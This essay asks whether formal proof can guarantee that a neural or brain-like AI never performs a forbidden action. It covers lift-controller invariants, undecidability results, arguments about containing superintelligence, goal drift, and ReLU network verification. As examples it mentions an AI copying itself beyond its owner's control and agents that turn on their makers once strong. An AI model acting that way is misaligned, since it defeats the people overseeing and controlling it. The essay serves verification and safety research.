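# Can it be proved that a neural or brain-like system will never perform certain actions?

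## What a proof that a machine will never act must contain

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, a circuit or another engineered system behaves as its designers require. Chip designers have long relied on it. Over the past decade researchers have also applied it to neural networks, which are programs that compute through many simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much it can prove about them. The hardest question is whether anyone could prove that a neural network, or a machine built like a brain, will never take a particular action, such as swinging a robot arm into a space where a person stands or copying itself onto a computer outside its owner's control.

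A proof that a machine will never do something has to cover every occasion, including those nobody thought to test. Testing cannot provide this, because it only records what the machine did during the tests. Computer scientists call a claim that something bad never happens a safety property, and any violation of it can be identified at a specific moment. "The lift never moves with its door open" is a safety property, because a full record of a violation would show when it happened. "The lift eventually comes" is not, because at any given moment the lift may still be on its way.

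### The form of the proof

The bad thing is the forbidden action, and the proof excludes only what its definition covers. That definition belongs to the specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The reasoning itself never touches metal and silicon. It concerns a formal model, a mathematical object that stands for the system, usually a set of possible states with rules for passing from one to the next. Premises tie the model to the real thing: assumptions about the machine or its surroundings on which the proof rests. Every proof of the kind in question then has the same form:

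M and E and D ⇒ for every time t, F does not occur at t

Here M stands for the premises about the machine (its rules, its starting state, its hardware working as specified), E for the premises about its surroundings (which inputs can arrive, who has access to the wiring), and D for the definition of the forbidden action F. Even the boundary between M and E is an assumption. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that in the usual mathematical model, an agent is a well-delineated entity that interacts with the world only through an action channel and an observation channel. But a robot is part of the world it acts on, and heat, dust or a screwdriver can affect it by other routes.

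Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, gives a very general statement of what must be proved. His agent acts and then perceives in each cycle. A history is the record so far, y₁x₁y₂x₂…yₙxₙ, with y for actions and x for perceptions, and the agent's policy P assigns a next action to every history. The specification is a set G of acceptable histories. An agent meets it if, from any history in G, the action that P picks keeps the history in G whatever perception comes next. Jilk also requires that the empty history be acceptable and that the agent always have an acceptable action available, since otherwise it could reach a point where every action is unacceptable. The same paper proves that no general procedure can decide for every agent whether it meets its specification, though it leaves room for hand-made proofs about particular agents. Jilk's example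 of an easy case is an agent that outputs no actions at all.

### A lift with two bits

The proof can also be easy for a useful machine. Suppose a lift controller must never let the lift move with the door open. Its whole memory is two bits, which record whether the door is open and whether the lift is moving. At the start, the door is closed and the lift is stationary. The controller may open the door only when the lift is stationary, and may start the motor only when the door is closed. It may close the door or stop the motor at any time.

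| Door open | Lift moving | How the controller gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | It starts here |
| 1 | 0 | It opens the door while the lift is still |
| 0 | 1 | It starts the motor while the door is closed |
| 1 | 1 | No permitted step leads here |

Only three of the four conceivable states are reachable. For a machine this small, the table is already a proof, but a second argument works without listing states. The condition "door closed or lift still" is an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every step preserves it. Opening the door preserves it because the lift is still when that happens, and starting the motor preserves it because the door is closed. Closing the door and stopping the motor also preserve it, since they only set bits back to 0. The condition therefore holds after any number of steps, and nobody has to check each journey.

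The proof also needs a premise that is easy to miss, that the controller carries out one command at a time. When the lift is at rest with the door closed, the rules permit both opening the door and starting the lift. If the controller could do both at the same instant, each command would pass its own check and the lift would enter the fourth state, moving with the door open. Writing a proof down tends to expose assumptions like this one, and some engineers would consider that much of its value.

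The controller can't detect the door directly. It reads a bit set by the door sensor, and the proof holds only if that bit matches the door's actual state. If the sensor sticks at "closed", the bit stays at 0 when the door opens at a floor. When somebody upstairs then presses the call button, the check passes and the motor starts with the door open. The forbidden action has happened even though the mathematics is correct, because the lift no longer meets the theorem's condition.

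The proof is still useful. It holds for the controller's own bits, which never indicate "open" and "moving" together. It also narrows the search after an accident, because if the lift moves with its door open, one of the listed premises must have been false. Most usefully, it reduces a question about all possible behaviour to a question about a few parts. If the reasoning is right, the chance of the forbidden action is no greater than the chance that some premise fails. With ten premises, each with at most one chance in a million of failing in a given year, the yearly risk is at most one in 100,000. An engineer who finds that too high can see which parts to improve, for example by adding a second sensor or a mechanical bar that holds the lift while the door is open.

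The specification has a different fault, which would remain even with perfect hardware. The rules let the door open whenever the lift is still, but the two bits don't record whether the lift is at a floor. A controller that opened the door between the third and fourth floors would therefore comply in full. It would pass verification, which checks a system against its specification, but the specification itself would fail validation, which checks that it matches what people need. More work on the proof would not reveal this gap, because someone has to consider where the lift might stop. The gap is wider for AI systems that plan and use tools. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey drawing on 262 papers, argues that validation of such systems must aim at acceptable behaviour over a whole course of planning, memory and tool use, because correct components do not guarantee it.

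### What changes when the machine learns

Nobody disputes that such proofs are possible for small, fixed programs. Even Yampolskiy (2020), who argues in *On Controllability of AI* that humans cannot fully control advanced AI, grants that a static tic-tac-toe program can be verified from its source code and is safe in every sense. The dispute is about systems that lack the features that made the lift easy to verify.

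A person wrote the lift's rules, but a neural network gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, until it gives the right outputs on a large set of examples. A network trained to run a lift might never open the door while moving, yet no line in it would correspond to "only when still". The prover has every weight and can build an exact formal model, but lacks a readable reason for the good behaviour that could serve as the invariant. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Its behaviour might be hard to predict even with the full blueprint.

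A brain's connections also keep changing as it learns or runs, which is called plasticity. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, by the neuroscience writer Steven Byrnes, explains that to a computer scientist plasticity just means that the algorithm has variables whose values can change, such as a counter or a video game player's health. The lift has plasticity in this sense too, but the proof about it still worked because its rules stay fixed while its bits change. In a network that goes on learning, the changing weights set the rules for choosing actions. If w is the weights and x is the input, the action at time t is f(wₜ, xₜ), and the next weights are wₜ₊₁ = u(wₜ, xₜ) for some learning rule u. What the machine will do next year on a given input therefore depends on everything it perceives between now and then, so a proof must cover every possible history of inputs, as Jilk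 notes. The developers must also redo the proof each time they modify the code. Jilk contrasts this with microprocessors, where formal proof has worked because people have built them before, so the specification doesn't change during the proof. Nobody has a settled specification for general intelligence.

The invariant argument for the lift did not involve counting its four states, so a large number of states does not by itself rule out such a proof. A network with a million 16-bit weights, small by current standards, has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings. The same argument would work for it if anyone could find a condition that the learning rule preserves and that excludes the forbidden action.

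A specification that mentions a "person" needs some tie between that word and something in the machine. A brain-like architecture is a design that copies the main computations of the brain, including continual learning and a world-model learned from experience. Its knowledge has no labels to supply that tie, and Byrnes describes the world-model as giant and shifting as the system runs. Learning can also weaken a tie once it exists. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues give the example of someone who values pets, who may come to think that the category should include cows and will then protect cows, although no preference has changed. They call this representation drift and distinguish it from motivation drift, where the preference itself changes, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. Either could make a system behave differently from what was proved about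 its original state. They warn that any learning at all may have such effects.

### Whether copying the brain makes matters worse

Some writers conclude that anyone who wants guarantees should not use the brain as a model. *Neuromorphic AI*, a reference page on the AI safety forum LessWrong, rates AI that borrows loosely from the brain as less safe than two alternatives. Whole brain emulation, which simulates a particular person's brain, would at least inherit that person's values. AI designed from scratch may allow good theoretical guarantees because its design is cleaner. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes a similar ranking to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and finds the logic sensible. A design loosely based on the brain would be messier than one from scratch, and so harder to align with chosen values, and it would lack the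 compassion of a copied human.

The LessWrong entry says only that a cleaner design may allow guarantees, and it cites none. The claim also depends on what "from scratch" means. Eth notes that people often picture AGI built from scratch as an extension of existing machine learning. Such a system has learned weights that nobody wrote, just as a brain-like one does. The contrast is sharp only if the designers of the alternative wrote its reasoning in a form they can inspect.

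*Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly, 2017) replies to the criticism. According to a summary posted on Hugging Face, the paper argues that verification is intractable for every kind of AGI, because the real world is unpredictable and no computation can validate actions in general. If so, being hard to verify doesn't put a brain-like design at a disadvantage. The design also has an advantage, because people know a good deal about how human minds behave and can use that knowledge to judge a machine that shares their main computations. The paper proposes building in social drives such as caregiving and affiliation, letting rewards fade once a need is met so that no single goal runs to extremes, and raising the system among people who set it good examples. *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that expectations about AGI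 safety should draw much more on animal and human intelligence, the only general intelligence that exists.

The first half of the reply is persuasive, though a problem that is "intractable in general" can still be tractable in particular cases, as the lift shows. The second half only supports expectations about what a human-like machine will usually do. Knowledge of human behaviour can't prove that the machine will "at no time" perform an action, and people with ordinary human drives do sometimes commit terrible acts. Those expectations also depend on how closely the builders have copied humans. On Byrnes's account, all human desires, including compassion, trace back to innate drives seated mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The source code of a brain-like AGI would have a slot for such drives, which its programmers could fill with anything. A machine that learned as humans do but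 had the wrong drives would be callously indifferent to people, and analogies with decent adults would then mislead. Herd and colleagues think a human-like motivation system would be easier to build and safer than hard-coded goals, but they concede that it might fail if the agent deliberately rewrote its own motives.

### Whether anyone needs the proof

Researchers disagree about how much AGI safety should rely on mathematical proof. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that the only path to guaranteed control of AGI is to build machines that provably meet human specifications. Omohundro had earlier called, on his site Self-Aware Systems, for a "rigorous science of the behavior of goal-driven systems". Jilk wants words such as "ensure" and "prove" dropped from discussions of AGI safety. In *Develop anthropomorphic AGI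 to save humanity from itself*, he urges developers to make AGI human-like throughout and rear it much like a child. Byrnes considers the safe use of brain-like AGI an unsolved technical problem and looks for progress in the design of its innate drives and its training.

Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer and former director of research at the Singularity Institute for AI (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), doubts that safety requires a proof. His 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* disputes the institute's central worry, that work towards advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design will very probably end the human race. He reconstructs the argument in three steps: an AGI without a provably friendly architecture would probably improve itself very fast; the result would probably be a superhuman mind of some arbitrary kind; and most possible minds do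 not fit the complex and fragile values of human beings. He accepts that the conclusion follows from these premises but rejects the premises.

Goertzel (2015) gives his reasons more fully in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name. He argues that a mind people engineer and teach is not picked at random from all possible minds, so the indifference of most possible minds to humans is little evidence about the ones people will make. He found the institute's theorems interesting as exploratory mathematics but without any particular implications for the practical world. He suggested instead experiments on systems below human level, for instance to learn when an agent that behaves well while weak will turn on its makers once strong. But he grants in the same review that the path of a self-improving superhuman intelligence will usually be very hard to predict, and that an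 AGI free to modify itself will probably drift from its original goals. If both are true, experiments on weak systems provide little evidence about strong ones.

In the 2010 essay, Goertzel also asked what "provably" could mean here, since a proof applies to the real world only under assumptions. He suggested that an AGI is provably safe if its safety follows from mathematics together with assumptions that some responsible party believes reasonable. The lift is provably safe in this sense, with the building's engineers as the responsible party. For AGI, he could only guess that the party might be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the Singularity Institute itself.

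## What undecidability results rule out

Computability theory is the study of which questions an algorithm can answer. Its main theorems are beyond dispute, but they rule out less than people often think. Some writers rely on the theory to argue that a safety proof for AGI is mathematically impossible, so it is pointless to ask whether AGI needs one.

### The halting problem and the harm problem

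A program given an input either eventually stops or runs forever. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that correctly determines which will happen for every program and input. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such algorithm exists.

Suppose a program D could correctly decide whether any program p halts on any input x. D(p, x) would always finish and return either "halts" or "runs for ever". Anyone could then write a program G that takes the code of a program p, computes D(p, p), and loops for ever if the result is "halts" or stops if it is "runs for ever". When G runs on its own code, it loops for ever if D(G, G) returns "halts" and stops if D(G, G) returns "runs for ever". D is wrong in both cases, so D can't exist. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no algorithm answers every instance of it correctly.

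Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, carried this result over to dangerous machines. Let HarmHumans be a piece of code that harms people and finishes in a finite time. Take any Turing machine T (Turing's idealised computer, with an unlimited tape for its memory) and any input I, and write a program with two instructions:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans.

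A program can have two instructions, the first to run another program T on an input I and the second to harm people. The first is only calculation and harms nobody. The program reaches the second only if T halts on I, so it is safe exactly when T never halts on I. A checker that could decide, for every program and input, whether harm will follow would therefore also solve the halting problem. No such checker exists, so no control system can block every harmful program while letting every harmless one run.

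*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists, so the program will never open the safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any test run of ordinary length.

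Undecidability rules out only a verifier that is both sound and complete. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of another program. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it settles every case, given enough time. A cautious reviewer could refuse every program whose text contains the command to open the safe. This reviewer is sound because it never lets a dangerous program through. It is not complete, because it refuses programs without settling whether they are dangerous, including the Goldbach program, which is probably harmless.

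### Rice's theorem and Jilk's agents

Harm is one of many undecidable properties. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem applies to properties of the outputs a program gives for its inputs, such as "accepts exactly one password", but not to properties of its text or structure, such as "has at most 100 states", which anyone can check by counting. The proof again uses a program that first runs T on I, and then behaves like a program that differs from a never-halting one in whether it has the property.

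In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that safety may depend partly on how a machine computes its outputs. For example, a machine could write a secret in its memory, where anyone with access could read it, then erase it and return the same output as a machine that never wrote it down. Rice's theorem does not apply to traits like this, so Fox considers it open whether containment is decidable, while granting that it is undecidable if only outputs matter. The gap looks narrow, because the argument from the two-instruction program doesn't need Rice's theorem. If HarmHumans is replaced with an instruction to write the secret in memory, the program keeps the secret exactly when T never halts, provided that running T doesn't leak it.

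Jilk's theorem of 2016 applies Rice's result to the question whether an agent's policy passes, meaning that it never leads from a good history (one in G) to a bad one. Jilk calls G viable if the empty history is good and every good history has a good continuation. G must also exclude at least one history. The proof has four main steps:

1. A policy is a computable function from histories to actions, so it is the kind of object that Rice's theorem covers.
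2. Some policy passes. Since every good history has a good continuation, one can define a policy that always chooses it.
3. Some policy fails. G excludes at least one history, b. Trace b backwards, one cycle at a time, to the last point where it was still good. Such a point exists because the empty history is good. A policy that takes the next action recorded in b from there can leave G.
4. Passing is therefore a non-trivial property, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm decides it for every policy.

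Step 2 has a gap. Jilk's formula for viability requires that for every good history, and for every perception that may come next, some action keeps the history good. But the agent has to act before it perceives. Take the rule that each action must match the perception that follows it. The formula counts this rule as viable, but no agent can be sure of obeying it without foreseeing the future. Every agent therefore fails, and for this rule an algorithm that always answers "fails" is always right. The theorem holds if viability instead requires a single action that keeps the history good whatever perception comes next, and if an algorithm can find that action. Most rules that anyone would want to impose on a robot could meet both conditions, so adding them weakens the theorem only slightly.

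Jilk calls the theorem unsurprising and, as mentioned, still allows for hand-made proofs.

### One program instead of all programs

Each of these theorems rules out a procedure that works for every program. The main reply is that a designer doesn't have to judge every program, and can choose one because it has a safety proof. Undecidability doesn't even apply to a single yes-or-no question, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. With one machine, the difficulty is finding out which answer is right.

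Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of limits and concluded that the deductive ones, including Turing's and Rice's, rule out "100%-guarantees for security". That is correct for a method meant to certify every possible program, but too strong for a program chosen so that a proof is possible.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think the restriction is useless for a superintelligence, because its makers would write it in a language that can express any computation and it would take the state of the world as its input. The choice of language doesn't rule out a proof, since an engineer can write the lift controller in such a language too and the invariant still holds. Even a machine that can run any computation may be unable to perform some actions.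 A programmable calculator with unlimited memory could run any program its owner typed in, and no algorithm could tell in general which of those programs would stop, but the calculator couldn't open a safe because its only output is a display. The breadth of the input is a more serious obstacle because it makes a proof harder to find, but undecidability doesn't imply that nobody can find one.

Their paper also uses an example that is now out of date. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts and leaves at least as many symbols behind as any other halting machine with the same number of states. The five-state record, set in 1989, was a machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. To confirm it, mathematicians had to show that no other five-state machine halts and leaves more symbols. In 2021 about 40 machines were still unresolved, because people believed that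 they never halt but couldn't prove it. The paper's argument was that if such small machines are this hard to analyze, a superintelligence must be harder. In 2024 the volunteers of the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the record. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size, but people proved what they needed to know about every five-state machine.

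No designer can have a sound verifier that certifies every safe program. Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program that any given sound verifier fails to certify. Suppose the verifier certifies a program when given a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that it can check. Let q be a program that searches all possible certificates for one that certifies q itself, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, q would open the safe, and the verifier would have certified a dangerous program. A sound verifier therefore accepts no certificate for q, so the search never ends and q never opens the safe. If the verifier's code is n bits long, q needs only about n bits too. Every sound verifier fails to certify infinitely many safe programs.

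Nobody needs the omitted program q, but the theorem leaves open whether programs people want are omitted too. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) take the hopeful view. They propose starting with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. This produces an infinite list of systems with the property, and they argue that developers should build from that list instead of trying to align an arbitrary AI afterwards. The approach works if the list contains a system that is capable enough, which they don't show.

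The reply also assumes that the designer chooses the system. Someone who trains a neural network chooses only its architecture and training procedure. Training then selects weights that perform well, whether or not anyone can prove anything about them. A regulator judging other people's systems is in a better position than the theorems suggest. The regulator can refuse any system submitted without a proof, because checking a finished proof is mechanical even when finding one is not.

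### What watching can and cannot establish

Testing can expose a violation, but no run of a safe program proves that it is safe. The number of steps before the forbidden action certifies that a program is unsafe, because anyone can run the program for that long and check. Pérez-Acle proves that better testing methods can't remove this difference. An algorithm can eventually identify every unsafe program, but any algorithm that eventually declares every safe program safe must also declare some unsafe ones safe. Otherwise, one could solve the halting problem by running both algorithms side by side until one of them answers.

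A finite proof can still show that a program is safe, as the lift's invariant does, even though no finite run can. The theorem rules out a system of certificates that covers every safe program and no unsafe ones.

Safety properties are easier to handle than the requirement that every customer eventually gets an answer. A program that answers today's customer may ignore tomorrow's, and a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer. Pérez-Acle proves that no algorithm can confirm compliance for every program that meets this requirement, and that none can confirm violation for every program that fails it.

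### Finite machines

Turing machines have unlimited memory, which real computers lack. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs without randomness or outside input, it must return to an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps, and from there it repeats itself. If it hasn't performed the forbidden action by then, it never will. With outside input, a checker has to follow every possible input from every state, as in the table for the lift, but the work is still finite. The question is therefore decidable for a real machine, as long as the model includes all the storage the machine can reach, such as disks elsewhere on a network.

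This helps less than it seems to, because there are too many states to check. One mebibyte of memory, far less than a cheap phone has, holds 8,388,608 bits, so it has 2 to the power 8,388,608 possible states, a number about 2.5 million digits long. A computer that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered all the states of a memory of only about 118 bits.

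There is also no shortcut that always works. Pérez-Acle considers a checker that must decide whether a program opens the safe within T steps. A program can run the checker on its own code, then open the safe if the verdict is "safe" and do nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". Either verdict is wrong if it arrives early enough for the program to act on it. A checker that is never wrong must therefore spend roughly T steps on that program, or about 2ᵐ steps if it has to cover machines with m bits. It also needs at least about as much memory as the machines it checks. Melo and colleagues similarly argue that verifying every computer of a given size takes a much bigger computer, which would itself need an even bigger one to verify it.

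They nevertheless find finiteness useful. An ordinary feed-forward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps. If its input has L bits, one can check it by trying all 2ᴸ inputs and applying a judge function that accepts or rejects each output. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with eight bits each, L is 6,272, so this is impractical. They therefore prefer to run the judge alongside the network and replace every output it rejects with a harmless default. There are more efficient methods than trying every input, but verifying fixed networks remains hard in the worst case.

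Running a system in a loop can remove the guarantee that it halts. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it emits an end marker, and nothing in its design ensures that it ever will, so developers cap the number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds an outer loop, which needs its own cap. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state. They acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned.

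Even among programs that always halt, safety is undecidable unless the inputs are limited in size, as they are for Melo and colleagues' networks. One example is a program that takes a number n, runs T on I for n steps, and does harm if T has stopped by then. It halts on every input, and it is safe exactly when T never halts on I. The lift controller never halts, yet four lines of a table are enough to settle whether it is safe. A more useful condition than halting is therefore a finite number of states and inputs or, failing that, a good invariant.

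### The objection from Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that assuming systems are finite only moves the undecidability to questions about all finite systems. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that hold in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as the states of a computer and the steps that connect them. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about "all" or "some" of those objects. For any Turing machine, one can write a first-order sentence that describes a complete halting run on a finite grid of times and tape cells. That sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts,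 so an algorithm that listed the sentences true in every finite structure could be used to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware.

This doesn't rule out verifying one given machine. Gumbau Mezquita notes that exhaustive search decides the question for any fixed finite structure. HeLooks for a guarantee across all structures because an AGI that rewrites itself might turn into any of them, so the argument is about systems that change. Even for infinitely many structures, Trakhtenbrot's theorem only excludes an algorithm that handles every sentence, so particular properties can still be proved. For example, the short proof about the lift covers buildings of every height because its invariant doesn't include the number of floors.

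Another of the paper's theorems does concern the fixed case. For some specifications, checking a finite structure is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast algorithm solves all such problems. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once, and illustrates this with chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many to analyze exhaustively.

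Chess also shows the limits of that conclusion. A bishop that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one, because every diagonal move keeps it on the same colour. This is a safety property, and its one-sentence proof covers every position. The hardness result applies to methods that must handle even the worst specifications. Proving that "the robot never swings its arm into the marked space" may be easy, like proving that the bishop stays on its colour, or hard, like working out who wins at chess, depending on the robot's design.

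### Whether every safe system has a proof

At the opposite extreme, Omohundro has argued that if a system is safe, then a proof of its safety exists. He made this argument in an online exchange with Andrew Dickson, who doubts that formal verification can do much for AI safety, and based it on Gödel's completeness theorem. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that if a first-order sentence is true in every model of a set of axioms, then it can be proved from those axioms. Here, a model is any structure in which all the axioms are true.

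By the theorem, a safety claim can be proved only if it is true in every model of the axioms. A system is safe in fact if the forbidden action never happens in the one model that matches the real world. Suppose the lift's door sensor could stick but never does, so the lift never moves with its door open. If the axioms describe only the controller, they also have models in which the sensor sticks and the lift moves with its door open, so the lift's safety can't be proved from them. In this case, adding a premise about the sensor would allow a proof, but that premise would need support of its own.

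Even when the axioms describe a program completely, there may be no proof that it never opens the safe. The axioms must also describe the numbers that count the program's steps, and first-order axioms cannot limit these to the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. There are always non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. A program may never open the safe at an ordinary step and yet open it at an extra step in one of these models. The extra steps correspond to no moment in real time, but they still prevent a proof, because anything that follows from the axioms must hold in the non-standard models too.

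Suppose an algorithm can list a consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that some true sentences cannot be proved from those axioms. Pérez-Acle's program q is an example. If the verifier checks proofs from the chosen axioms, q searches for a proof that it will never open the safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the axioms prove only truths, q never opens the safe, but the axioms cannot prove this. Someone who trusts the axioms can see that q never opens the safe and may add this as a new axiom, but a new version of q can then be built for the enlarged set.

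So the claim is false for programs with unlimited memory and a fixed set of axioms. A weaker version is true. If no proof from the premises rules out the forbidden action, then in some model the premises hold and the action occurs. Such a model is sometimes non-standard and of little practical interest, but it can also reveal a missing premise, such as the one about the sensor.

For a finite machine with an exact list of its possible steps, Omohundro's claim holds without Gödel's results, because a complete record of the exhaustive search is a proof. But for one mebibyte of memory, a record that listed every state separately would need far more pages than there are atoms in the observable universe. Omohundro accepts that proofs about complex systems can be very long and recommends designing systems to be easy to verify. An invariant like the lift's is one way to keep the proof short.

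## Proving a property of a single decision by a fixed network

Once a trained network's weights are fixed, a verifier can try to determine whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output. Verifiers now do this routinely for networks of moderate size. In the general form of a safety proof, the fixed weights are part of M, the region of inputs is part of E, and an inequality on the outputs is part of D. The proof doesn't need to account for time because it covers only one decision.

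Many of these networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and returns z. If z is negative, the unit is inactive and returns 0. The graph of this function is two straight lines that meet at a bend. A network of ReLUs is linear wherever no unit crosses its bend, but the bends make the network hard to verify.

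### A network with two units

Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(2x)

The output y might set a motor's speed, with any value above 0.25 forbidden. A proof needs an upper bound on y of at most 0.25 that holds for every x in the range.

Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, records only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since 2x lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2, and half of it lies between 0 and 1. The largest possible difference is 1 − 0, so y ≤ 1. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether y can exceed 0.25. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units having the same input x, so it combines ReLU(x) = 1, which requires x = 1, with ReLU(2x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.

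Straight lines preserve part of that connection. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins the two ends of its graph. ReLU(2x) never falls below the line s·2x, for any s from 0 to 1. Substituting both lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − s·x = ½ + (½ − s)·x

If s is 0 or 1, the right-hand side still reaches 1 at one end of the range. If s is ½, x disappears and y ≤ ½. No other s gives a tighter bound, because at x = 0 the right-hand side is always ½.

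Splitting the range at x = 0 removes the remaining error. If x is 0 or more, y = x − ½·2x = 0. If x is 0 or less, both units return 0, so y = 0. The output is always 0, so the forbidden action never occurs. The other two calculations are also sound, since their upper bounds of 1 and 0.5 are correct, but they are not precise enough to prove the property.

### Bound propagation and branching

Bound propagation extends the first two methods to large networks. It computes bounds for every unit in the first layer, uses them to bound the second layer, and continues to the output. If a unit's sum stays on one side of 0 throughout the region, the unit is decided, and one straight line describes it exactly. Straight-line bounds introduce error only at undecided units, whose sums can take either sign, but this error can grow in later layers.

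If the final bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. It either divides the input region or treats an undecided unit as active in one case and inactive in the other, then computes tighter bounds for each case. It closes a case when the bounds exclude the forbidden output or the case's conditions contradict each other, and otherwise splits the case again. Most tools also search directly for an input that violates the property, since one such input disproves it.

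Once every unit is decided, the network is linear and standard methods can solve the case exactly. Branch and bound can therefore be complete for ReLU networks, but k undecided units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. The two units in the example have four combinations, but one split was enough because both units bend at x = 0. A network with 300 undecided units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so a verifier has to rule out most of them many at a time.

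*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that such a proof was feasible for a network of practical use. Its algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets some units temporarily violate the ReLU equation, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into cases only after repeated repairs. In the experiments, often only about 10% of the units needed splitting.

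### Why the worst case is hard

The same paper proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any permitted input to a ReLU network produces a forbidden output, when linear conditions define the permitted inputs and forbidden outputs. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate is an input that produces a forbidden output, and a computer can check it by running the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for one would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

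The proof starts from 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "a or b or not c". The proof turns any such list into a network:

1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
2. Each clause with values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 0 if all three values are 0, and 1 otherwise.
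3. The output adds up the results for all n clauses, and the forbidden output is n.

The network can produce the forbidden output exactly when some choice satisfies every condition in the list. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The proof must also exclude inputs such as 0.5, but the device printed in the paper does not. It computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε and requires a result between 0 and ε. An input of 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. The theorem still holds because the device is easy to repair. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so requiring it to be 0 leaves only the inputs 0 and 1.

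Like the PSPACE-hardness result, it concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be easy to verify. The difficulty depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. For example, the two-unit network always outputs 0, and so does a network whose weights are all 0, but interval arithmetic would verify the second at once. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, describes a general result that networks interval arithmetic can verify can approximate the others, though constructing one probably takes exponential effort. Designers therefore have some freedom to make verification easier.

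Deciding whether a network can violate the property is NP-complete, so any violation has a short proof, but no known kind of short proof works for every safe network. In the worst case, the proof of safety is a list of cases that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks to replace it in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

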